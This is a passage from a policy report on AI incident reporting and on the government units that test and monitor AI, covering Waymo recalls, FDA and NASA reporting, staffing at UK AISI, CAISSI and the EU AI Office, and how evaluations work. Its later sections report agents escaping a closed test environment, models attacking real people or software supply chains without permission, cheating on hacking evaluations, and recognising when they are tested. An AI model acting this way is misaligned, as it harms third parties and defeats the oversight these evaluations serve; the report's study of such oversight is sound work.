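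California could act within six days because its Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits that Waymo needs. The department changed both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It could do this without first finding out why the cars had entered the closures or waiting for a repair. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban applies only in California, but Waymo also halted freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

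If Waymo is right that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, a ban like this could lead to more injuries, because some passengers will switch to more dangerous cars. The department limited this risk by banning the cars only from freeways, where it had seen the failures.

Waymo's two recalls cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A software recall may not require taking vehicles to a garage. Waymo finished the update on police hand signals 13 days before it filed that recall, so the filing mainly put a completed repair on the public record. It filed the recall over freeway closures before it had a remedy, and the halt to freeway rides was the only protection.

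The public record is useful because repairs can fail. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an update from late 2025 had worked. The update was meant to make Waymo's cars wait behind school buses that were flashing their red lights, but Waymo had already reported the repair as done when most of the violations occurred. The freeway problem also returned after a recall. A regulator that closed each case when the new software was released would have missed both failures, so companies should have to keep reporting after a repair, and their reports should cover the specific behaviour it was meant to stop.

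### Medical devices and the slow loss of accuracy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that use AI. Gailmard and colleagues explain that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. The database therefore mostly contains events that manufacturers have heard about.

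That arrangement suits hardware. When an infusion pump stops, a nurse notices, the event has a time and a place, and an engineer can inspect the pump. But a program that reads scans can become less accurate, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner, while still producing results that look normal.

Suppose a program is meant to find 90% of lung cancers, and a hospital scans 50 patients a year who have the disease. The program will miss about five of them even when it works as intended, so a single miss is not evidence of a fault. If its accuracy falls to 84%, it will miss about eight. An unchanged program would miss eight or more by chance in about one year out of eight, so the hospital has little reason to suspect a problem. Doctors may also discover a missed cancer only months later, when the patient falls ill. No single event would therefore prompt anyone to report a faulty device.

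Across 200 such hospitals, the number of missed cancers would rise from about 1,000 a year to 1,600, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance. But detecting it would require collecting the program's results and the patients' later diagnoses from all the hospitals. Individual reports of harm cannot replace this data, for the same reason that NHTSA's files cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

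Gailmard and colleagues point to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a system vaccine regulators use to test data repeatedly as it arrives, which lets them detect problems sooner and with more statistical power. A similar system for AI devices would track accuracy by hospital and software version. It would cost more than a reporting form, require hospitals to share records, and have to wait for the diagnoses it depends on. Ordinary reports remain cheaper and quicker for confusing instructions and abrupt failures, such as a result attached to the wrong patient.

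### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The United States divides aviation reporting and investigation among separate bodies. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Pilots, controllers and other staff can report near misses and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA set up in 1975 but handed to the space agency NASA to run.

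A pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and passes too close to another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and the pilot may be the only person who understands what happened. If the pilot could report it only to the authority that can suspend their licence, staying silent would be safer for them. The pilot can instead report to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the report. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report in enforcement, and filing it gives the pilot some protection against a suspension. Reporting is then in the pilot's interest, and the FAA learns that the wording of the instruction is easy to misread.

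Separation also helps because, as Wei and Heim note, a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that make its own supervision look bad. NASA has less to lose if reports reveal a pattern of problems in air traffic control, and an accident board has no rules of its own to defend, so it can criticise the regulator's. Companies also cooperate more readily with the board's investigations, partly because doing so gives them access to information about the accident.

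The NASA system has received more than two million reports, and it is valuable because so many of them describe events that did no damage. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A mandatory system limited to serious harm would have missed almost all of those incidents.

Confidentiality alone is not enough to make such a system work, however. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of its system, and it runs other voluntary programmes in partnership with labour unions. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join as willingly, because developers compete fiercely, already hold back technical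 details, and have almost no unionised staff. A close partnership between developers and a regulator might also make the regulator too sympathetic to the companies.

These doubts apply mainly to companies. An engineer who has seen agents reach the internet from a closed test environment is in much the same position as the pilot, and could report to a body like NASA without waiting for the employer to join. But removing names would protect the engineer less than the pilot, because there are so few frontier developers that an unusual event could identify the team.

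### Seven choices and three kinds of reporter

Wei and Heim compare nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They use seven design choices to describe any reporting system. The table shows these choices for the vehicle, device and aviation systems.

| Design choice | NHTSA's crash order | FDA device reports | NASA's aviation system |
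|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find defects and enforce the law | Find unsafe products | Learn from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Listed companies, to the regulator | Companies, hospitals, clinicians and patients, to the regulator | Aviation staff, to a body that cannot punish |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger went | Crashes | Harm and malfunctions | Mostly near misses and hazards |
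| Duty to report | Mandatory | Mandatory for some, voluntary for others | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Company named in public | Manufacturer named in public | Details removed |
| What follows | Investigation, recall | Recall, regulatory decisions | Safety warnings, anonymised reports |

The design choices in a reporting system depend on one another. A system meant to hold companies responsible needs names and penalties, which can discourage the open reporting that a system meant for learning needs. Wei and Heim find that systems built for both purposes are rare, and suggest that governments with both aims set up separate systems. This is a problem for laws that require the same office to receive candid early warnings and prepare the case for a fine.

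They also find good evidence that the exact wording of reporting rules matters. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their data breach reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Dixon and Frase, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want three kinds of incident report: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and others who know about an incident, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They argue that each kind misses something. Healthcare relied heavily on voluntary reports and ended up with missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare. Mandatory reports cover only what the law lists, and citizens see only what happens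 in public. The Waymo case supports this argument, because a mandatory system with large fines did not cover the freeway closures, while a bystander's video could show a dangerous manoeuvre at once.

The benefits office with the faulty chatbot would gain most from the citizen channel, but the channel would have to start at the office. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A national web form for AI complaints would therefore receive only a small share of the problems people notice. Requiring offices and companies to pass on clusters of similar complaints would probably bring in more reports.

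Researchers disagree about where these reports should go. Dixon and Frase propose one national framework with minimum requirements that each agency adapts to its own field. Gailmard and colleagues, who compared 11 reporting systems and reviewed 21 studies of how such systems perform, would extend the existing ones. They would send failures of AI medical devices to the FDA and aviation failures to the NASA system, with cross-references between agencies. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, argues that this can be done without large new spending or new agencies.

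Extending existing reporting systems is quicker for cars and scanners, but it doesn't help with products that have no safety regulator, such as the benefits chatbot, and it can multiply paperwork. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. As a remedy, they describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, a single contact point that takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and other events and forwards each one to the right agency. An AI version could keep the reports that no agency is responsible for, which would at least show how many there are.

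### Where the comparison with cars and aircraft fails

Reports about an aircraft model accumulate because the model stays much the same for years, but software may change every week. If a fleet of cars produces 104 crash reports a year and its operator releases a new version each week, each version averages two reports, too few to tell whether it is worse than the last. Combining versions gives larger numbers but hides which one introduced the fault. Analysts therefore need to know which version was running, but NHTSA lets companies ask to keep that confidential. Regulators could accept leaving it out of published files as long as they have the information themselves. Frequent updates also help, because a good fix can reach every car within days.

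The same AI model can also be built into thousands of products across many industries, whereas most aviation incidents stay within one industry. A flaw in a language model could cause a wrong note in a hospital, bad advice in a benefits office and a faulty instruction in a warehouse, and three authorities would each receive one puzzling report. NHTSA gives reports about the same crash a shared number so that readers can match them. A shared number for each underlying model would let authorities match failures across products, provided deployers know which model they are using.

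Pesticide reporting may be a better guide for AI than aircraft reporting, because many people handle pesticides far from the manufacturer, and the harm can appear in a field worker or in someone who eats the crop. Farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies all contribute reports. Local and state bodies sort these and pass the important ones upwards. Wei and Heim think AI could need a network at least as complicated. Such a network takes a long time to build, and it works only if the local bodies recognise that a strange case might involve AI.

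The causes of AI failures are also harder to find than those of air crashes. Crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, and they have methods agreed over decades. Wei and Heim point out that AI has no agreed methods for investigation and that its failures are often probabilistic, which makes them hard to reproduce. Robotaxis are easier to investigate because their cameras and sensors record the scene. Investigations of other AI systems will depend on how much those systems record.

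NHTSA's 30-second rule avoids the question of cause at the reporting stage, but a similar rule for chatbots, requiring a report whenever a user dies soon after a conversation, would be impractical. In a country where one person in 40,000 dies each day, about 750 of a chatbot's 30 million daily users would die each day if they died at the average rate, and most of those deaths would have nothing to do with the chatbot. A usable rule would need a further condition that the company can check in its logs, such as whether the conversation concerned suicide or the dose of a medicine.

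## The technical staff and units that do the monitoring

A reporting rule that depends on a company's logs works only if the government employs people who can read those logs, and few governments employ many. Britain has the largest team, but it has no legal power to demand anything from a company. California and New York require developers to report, but the reports go to offices that mainly handle disasters or financial regulation.

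### Six jobs, and what fails without them

Monitoring needs at least six kinds of work. In a small unit one person may do several of them, though few people have all the skills. The table illustrates each kind using the invented benefits chatbot, which gave carers wrong advice because a rules file was missing.

| Job | In the chatbot case | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | Links complaints from several offices to one supplier | Each office closes its complaints as misunderstandings |
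| Data analysis | Estimates how many carers got wrong advice | The regulator cannot tell ten victims from two thousand |
| Model testing | Repeats the same questions and measures how often the chatbot errs | The supplier can call the failure a one-off |
| Forensic investigation | Traces the wrong answers to the missing file | The supplier may change the model and leave the file missing |
| Legal work | Demands the logs and drafts an order that survives an appeal | The supplier can refuse or delay |
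| Sector expertise | Knows which carers qualify for the allowance | Testers accept a fluent answer that is wrong |

A team of AI specialists is most likely to lack an expert in the sector where the AI is used. An engineer could ask a chatbot a thousand questions, get consistent answers and pass it without noticing that the answers follow last year's rules, which look as plausible as this year's.

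Taking in reports takes few resources and is easy to neglect, as with the general public inbox that received OpenAI's Medicare notice. Ordinary officials can do much of this work if they know what an AI failure looks like. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions a frontier AI course, developed with help from UK AISI staff, that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Such a course might teach a call handler to pass on a strange complaint, though it will not train forensic investigators.

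### How the main units compare

| Unit | Main task | Power over companies | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests advanced models and advises ministers | None | About 200 staff, over half of them technical |
| CAISSI (US) | Tests models and writes guidance | None | $10 million a year |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (US) | Security of advanced AI | No regulatory power | Secret |
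| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | Analyses the algorithms of large platforms | Works through the Commission's powers | Part of the Commission's research service |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Supervise high-risk systems | Can demand documents and data once the rules apply | Differs by country |
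| California's emergency office | Receives incident reports | The attorney general seeks penalties | Emergency and cybersecurity staff |
| New York's AI office | Receives reports from 2027 and assesses developers | The attorney general seeks penalties | Starts work on reports in January |

Britain's institute is the best documented. DSIT (2026), the annual report of the science department that housed it, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for a new director, gives a total of about 200 staff and describes the technical team as the largest of its kind in any government. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the total at roughly 100, which is consistent with counting only technical staff. The institute has two equal leaders, a chief research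 officer who runs the science and a director who runs policy, national security and operations.

The institute's government backing stood at £360 million, or about $480 million, in May 2026. In October the chancellor added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). These sums do not show annual spending. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a better indication, putting the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per member of staff, which also has to cover computing and grants to outside researchers.

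Even this unit is mainly a research body. The advertisement lists research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security among the unit's functions, but it doesn't mention a desk that receives incident reports. In October 2026 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were still working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that this "will require the development of new expertise and capabilities".

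### Three names for the American centre

The American counterpart is part of NIST, an agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The first change moved the emphasis from safety in general to security and standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models, but said that lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority, which they have not done. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's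 "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research. The centre depends on agreements with companies, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering assessments before and after release.

The centre's budget is the same $10 million that Gailmard and colleagues reported for fiscal year 2024, although AI models have become far more capable since then. The centre lost one director within days of appointment in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

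The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. But a hospital or state regulator cannot learn from a draft method whether a particular model is safe to use.

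The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA can compare an AI incident with its classified intelligence on foreign hackers, so it may recognise an attack that CAISSI would mistake for a malfunction. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this work the NSA can handle because it keeps its staffing and budgets secret.

### Stronger powers in Europe

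The EU AI Office has broad legal powers but its specialist staff are spread thinly, which is the opposite of the problem at Britain's institute. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also promote AI research, help industry adopt the technology and handle international policy. Comparing that number with Britain's 200 would therefore overstate how many people in Brussels can test a model or examine its logs.

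A scientific panel of experts is meant to make up part of the shortfall. The Commission may appoint up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms, and the AI Act requires them to be independent of any AI provider. They advise on which models count as posing systemic risk and help develop methods for evaluating them. The panel's one formal power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", setting out the facts and its reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to demand information or evaluate the model, after informing the board of member-state representatives.

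The alert gives outside scientists a recognised way to prompt an inquiry without waiting for a company's report, but the Commission does not have to act on it. Because panel members have other jobs, they are more useful for questions such as whether a new kind of behaviour is dangerous than for long, urgent tasks such as reading server logs.

National market surveillance authorities will handle most everyday harms from high-risk systems. Article 70 of the Act requires each country to give them enough money and permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. Governments must report to the Commission on these resources every two years. The requirement formally covers most of the six jobs, but it sets no minimum number of staff, so a small country could assign only two officials to the work and then lose one of them.

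Authorities can also ask the scientific panel for help, although they may have to pay for it. This is a sensible way to share rare skills among 27 countries, provided an authority already has someone who can ask the experts a precise question and understand the answer.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is an older example of the same division of labour. It has supported enforcement of the Digital Services Act since 2023. Its data scientists and social scientists study how large online platforms recommend and moderate content, while Commission lawyers run the cases and can order a platform to explain its algorithms. The largest platforms pay a fee towards the cost of their supervision.

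### State offices that receive the reports

California's emergency office is well equipped to receive incident reports. It has duty officers at all hours and a cybersecurity centre that already shares information with other agencies. But SB 53 does not require it to hire anyone who can examine an AI model, and some of its decisions call for more than cybersecurity expertise. Whether an incident fits the law's deception category, for example, depends partly on catastrophic risk, which few experts in network attacks are trained to judge.

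New York placed its office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has required those firms to report cyber incidents within 72 hours for years, so it knows how to manage short deadlines and follow up on late reports. The AI office must also assess large frontier developers and publish an annual report. For that, it will need to hire model testers or formally arrange to borrow them. If California and New York each try to build a full team, they will compete for the same few people. A joint technical team would make more sense, since the two states' definitions match.

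### Inside the regulator or apart from it

Britain has kept AI testing separate from regulation. In October 2025, a peer asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding powers, and the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Separating testing from enforcement makes it easier for companies to be open. The New York Times reports that a British team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. A company that expected a fine for every weakness might have its lawyers respond instead of its engineers. NASA's aviation reporting system also keeps reporting separate from enforcement.

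The arrangement works less well when something has gone wrong and the company does not want to talk about it. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister who was asked how the institute receives information on incidents pointed to its collaboration with developers. That leaves out any incident a developer keeps to itself, and any developer or deployer with no such relationship, such as the supplier of the benefits chatbot.

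A unit inside a regulator can use a finding to demand records and then issue an order, without first persuading another body that the matter is urgent. Its engineers also learn what evidence a court will accept. But their work has to follow the timetable of legal cases, and companies will treat every conversation with them as part of a possible case.

Putting technical staff inside the regulator makes more sense for serious incidents, where the government must be able to get the logs, than for near misses, where separation works better. A government can get the benefits of both arrangements by keeping its testers separate and letting regulators commission work from them, as the Commission does with its platform scientists. Companies would then need to know in advance which findings the testers must pass on.

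### One team or many small ones

The same shortage of people affects whether every sector regulator should have its own AI experts. Suppose a country has 12 sector regulators and can recruit 24 specialists. Two specialists at each regulator could not cover all six jobs, and one resignation would halve a regulator's capacity. A central team of 24 could include six forensic investigators and eight testers, and it could notice that a hospital and a benefits office had trouble with the same underlying model.

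The central team would know little about benefits rules or lung scans, though, and its staff would probably rather work on frontier models than on a local office's chatbot. Britain's institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation, which leaves everyday errors to regulators that may have no AI specialists. Sector regulators also have the legal powers and already know the firms.

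The best use of 24 people would be to pool the rare technical skills in a central team and leave judgments about harm to the sector regulators. Each regulator would still need one or two staff of its own who can recognise an AI problem, and a guaranteed share of the central team's time. Without that guarantee, the team would deal with every incident at a frontier developer before it got to the chatbot.

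### Hiring people whom companies also want

Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. The institute's maximum is less than a tenth of a $2 million package, so it can compete for staff only through its mission and its access to unreleased models.

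It reaches that salary through a supplement. AISI's *Careers* explains that technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which is paid like ordinary salary. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only. For someone with a £60,000 base salary and a £40,000 allowance, the contribution would be £17,382, against £28,970 if the whole £100,000 counted. The allowance lets the government offer market-related pay without raising pension costs in proportion.

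Slow hiring was another obstacle. Civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, but AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, approved exceptions to this rule for a whole class of roles at once. The institute could then hire a small number of people within set limits, provided each passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results before raising the number, and it publishes the more senior appointments. Other public bodies have since adopted the method.

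Security vetting is harder to speed up. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but some roles need a clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A forensic specialist hired from San Francisco may therefore be unable to work on a classified incident for some time.

The exceptions suit fixed-term work, and some recruits describe their time as a "tour of duty". This keeps skills fresh but makes continuity difficult, because a year-long investigation may continue after the contracts of the people who began it have ended. The institute's careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director. Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, though the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed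 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she remains as vice-chair.

Secondees, who are on loan from another employer, bring current knowledge and cost less to recruit. Because they will return to that employer, they should not investigate it or its close rivals. Contractors are useful when many incidents arrive in the same month, but a firm that also sells tests to developers has a reason not to offend them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose that Britain's accreditation service certify private testing firms against requirements that the institute helps to write. Certification could show that a firm is competent, but it would not remove the conflict of interest if the developer pays for the testing.

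Permanent civil servants make the most sense for intake, legal work and keeping records of past incidents, where continuity matters most. Testing and forensics change fast enough to justify paying staff more and hiring them on shorter contracts.

### Access and independence

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective but warn that its access to unreleased models depends on goodwill. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the company announced the model. In September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain got its access back after 17 days.

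The American government was the obstacle to the institute's access in September, so Britain would probably have needed a diplomatic agreement even if it had a law compelling access. Such a law would have left the developers with conflicting demands from two governments, and most of them have their headquarters, staff and computers in the United States. A law is still the usual remedy when access is voluntary, and the institute would need one to deal with a reluctant company.

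Closeness to companies also creates personal conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion, so the rule that protected the institute cost him a lot of money. Other bodies have been less strict. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, after taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked whether some conflicts are too serious for the usual remedy of sitting out certain decisions. For a unit that investigates incidents, the answer should be yes, because its head cannot sit out every case involving a leading developer.

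A unit needs distance from its own government too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both views could be right, so publication matters because it lets outsiders check whether a centre's published findings change under political pressure. CAISSI no longer publishes its evaluations.

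Britain's institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Parliament has had trouble reaching it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee's July request was not confirmed until September, and that the institute then offered a date during a recess. Government departments were being reorganised at the time. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told peers that such changes take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly). A unit with its own statute would be less exposed to reorganisations, and the statute could set out its duties to Parliament.

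### What the bills in Congress would change

Three proposals in Congress would give the United States the legal powers that CAISSI lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to report to California and New York.

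| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

All three would move the American system towards the European one, which puts technical staff and enforcement in the same body. CAISI, already in the Commerce Department, would be the obvious source of staff. But companies cooperate with it partly because NIST does not regulate them, and a merger could make them less open with the government. The department also exists to promote American business, so the new regulator would need protection from the influence of its own secretary as well as that of the companies.

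The MONITOR Act would put the most pressure on staffing, because every advanced model would have to wait for a decision. With too few testers, the regulator would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. It might also move staff from monitoring models already in use, because companies would complain about slow approvals, while users such as carers can't report a chatbot's error if they never learn of it.

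Evaluators inside companies would help the government most in learning about incidents that outsiders cannot see. A resident evaluator at OpenAI could have told the government about the agents' internet access in late May, well before the breach of Hugging Face. The evaluator would need the right to see internal tests and report directly to the regulator, because someone who sees only what managers choose to show adds little to a written report.

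Inspectors who work in a company's offices every day may come to share its view of what is normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, limits this risk by moving them to another site after some years. An AI regulator could rotate its evaluators more often and bar them from joining a company they had just inspected.

A national government could afford the salaries, but CAISSI could not on its current budget. Four evaluators at each of five companies, paid the British maximum of about $195,000 each, would cost $3.9 million a year, or 39% of the centre's budget. That excludes the cost of computers and of analysing what the evaluators send back.

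Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if it passed in March 2027, evaluators would be in place around September 2028. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any proposal that has not passed by then.

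## What government evaluators can measure and see

Government testers measure what an AI model can do, while usage data shows what people do with it. Testing shows officials which harms have become possible, so they know what to look for when monitoring use. It also lets them check whether a failure in one model occurs in others. In August 2026 the UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. By late September AISI had a simulation of such attacks. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

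### A government evaluation, step by step

The institute described its method in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024.

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with an access agreement. Testers need more access than customers will get, so the institute asks for a copy that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and discussions with the engineers who know the model best. It also wants companies to promise not to log its test questions, because a developer that had them could train a model to pass.

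The testers then choose tasks by working backwards from a possible harm. If they are worried about an inexperienced criminal, their prompts should reflect that person's limited knowledge. They write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, since they may have little time afterwards.

The test runs come in levels, and a worrying result at one level leads to the next.

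| Level | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks | A few days, or up to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Tune prompts by hand, invent new attacks on safeguards, bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine | Several weeks |

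Some tasks are easy to grade. In many hacking exercises, testers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, on a computer, and the model passes if it submits the flag. For open-ended answers, another AI model applies a marking guide that experts wrote, and the institute calibrates that model's marks against human ones. Testers also have to check how the tested model reached its answer, because undetected cheating makes it look more capable than it is. The American centre, under its earlier name CAISI, found three cases in which GPT-5 had passed a hacking exercise by looking up the solution online. In July 2026 the UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

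A score means little without a baseline, such as human performance or the results of other models. The two governments' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with other models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

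Those numbers probably understate the practical risk from Kimi K3. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal may get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses. But the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

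Evaluators finish by reporting their results, which developers use to repair safeguards. The UK government says the findings also inform policy decisions and its work with national security partners and other countries. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Neither government could stop the download, but the timing of the assessment mattered as much as its content because it gave companies with weak networks some warning.

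The institute does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young. A good result is not evidence that a chatbot will answer correctly about this year's benefits rules.

### What testing before release misses

An elevated test takes several weeks, and a developer close to launch may not want to wait that long. Sometimes the testers get no early access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that the White House asked the two companies to temporarily keep new models from the British institute. The request reportedly covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

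AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the August incident and could resume most testing only around 1 October. Even with early access, it could not have run those tests before the September launches. How much time the American testers get is unclear. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

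Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In April 2026 the UK AISI reported that it had put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to remove identifying clues. The agent still named the institute, inferred who was operating it and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. It therefore had the information it needed to act differently in the test than elsewhere, though the experiment does not prove that it would have. A model could hide an ability in one test and behave better than usual in another. Testers can make their prompts more realistic, but they need records of real use to know whether the results hold outside the test.

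The amount of computing a tester allows also changes the result. In one series of hacking tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per task so that it can compare results over time. Under this limit, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The institute acknowledges that the limit understates what the best models can do. A determined attacker would not keep to it, so governments also need tests with a higher limit to judge a threat. The limit in Kimi K3's simulated attack was 100 million tokens, 40 times as high.

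Testing just before release comes too late for some risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that during such a period someone could steal the model or misuse it from inside the company. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion is a more extreme case, because it had no planned launch to prompt a test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

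### Testing again after release

AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version later succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, an improvement that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The result is still a reason to test again with more attempts, and a government that had tested the model only once would not have known about the possible improvement.

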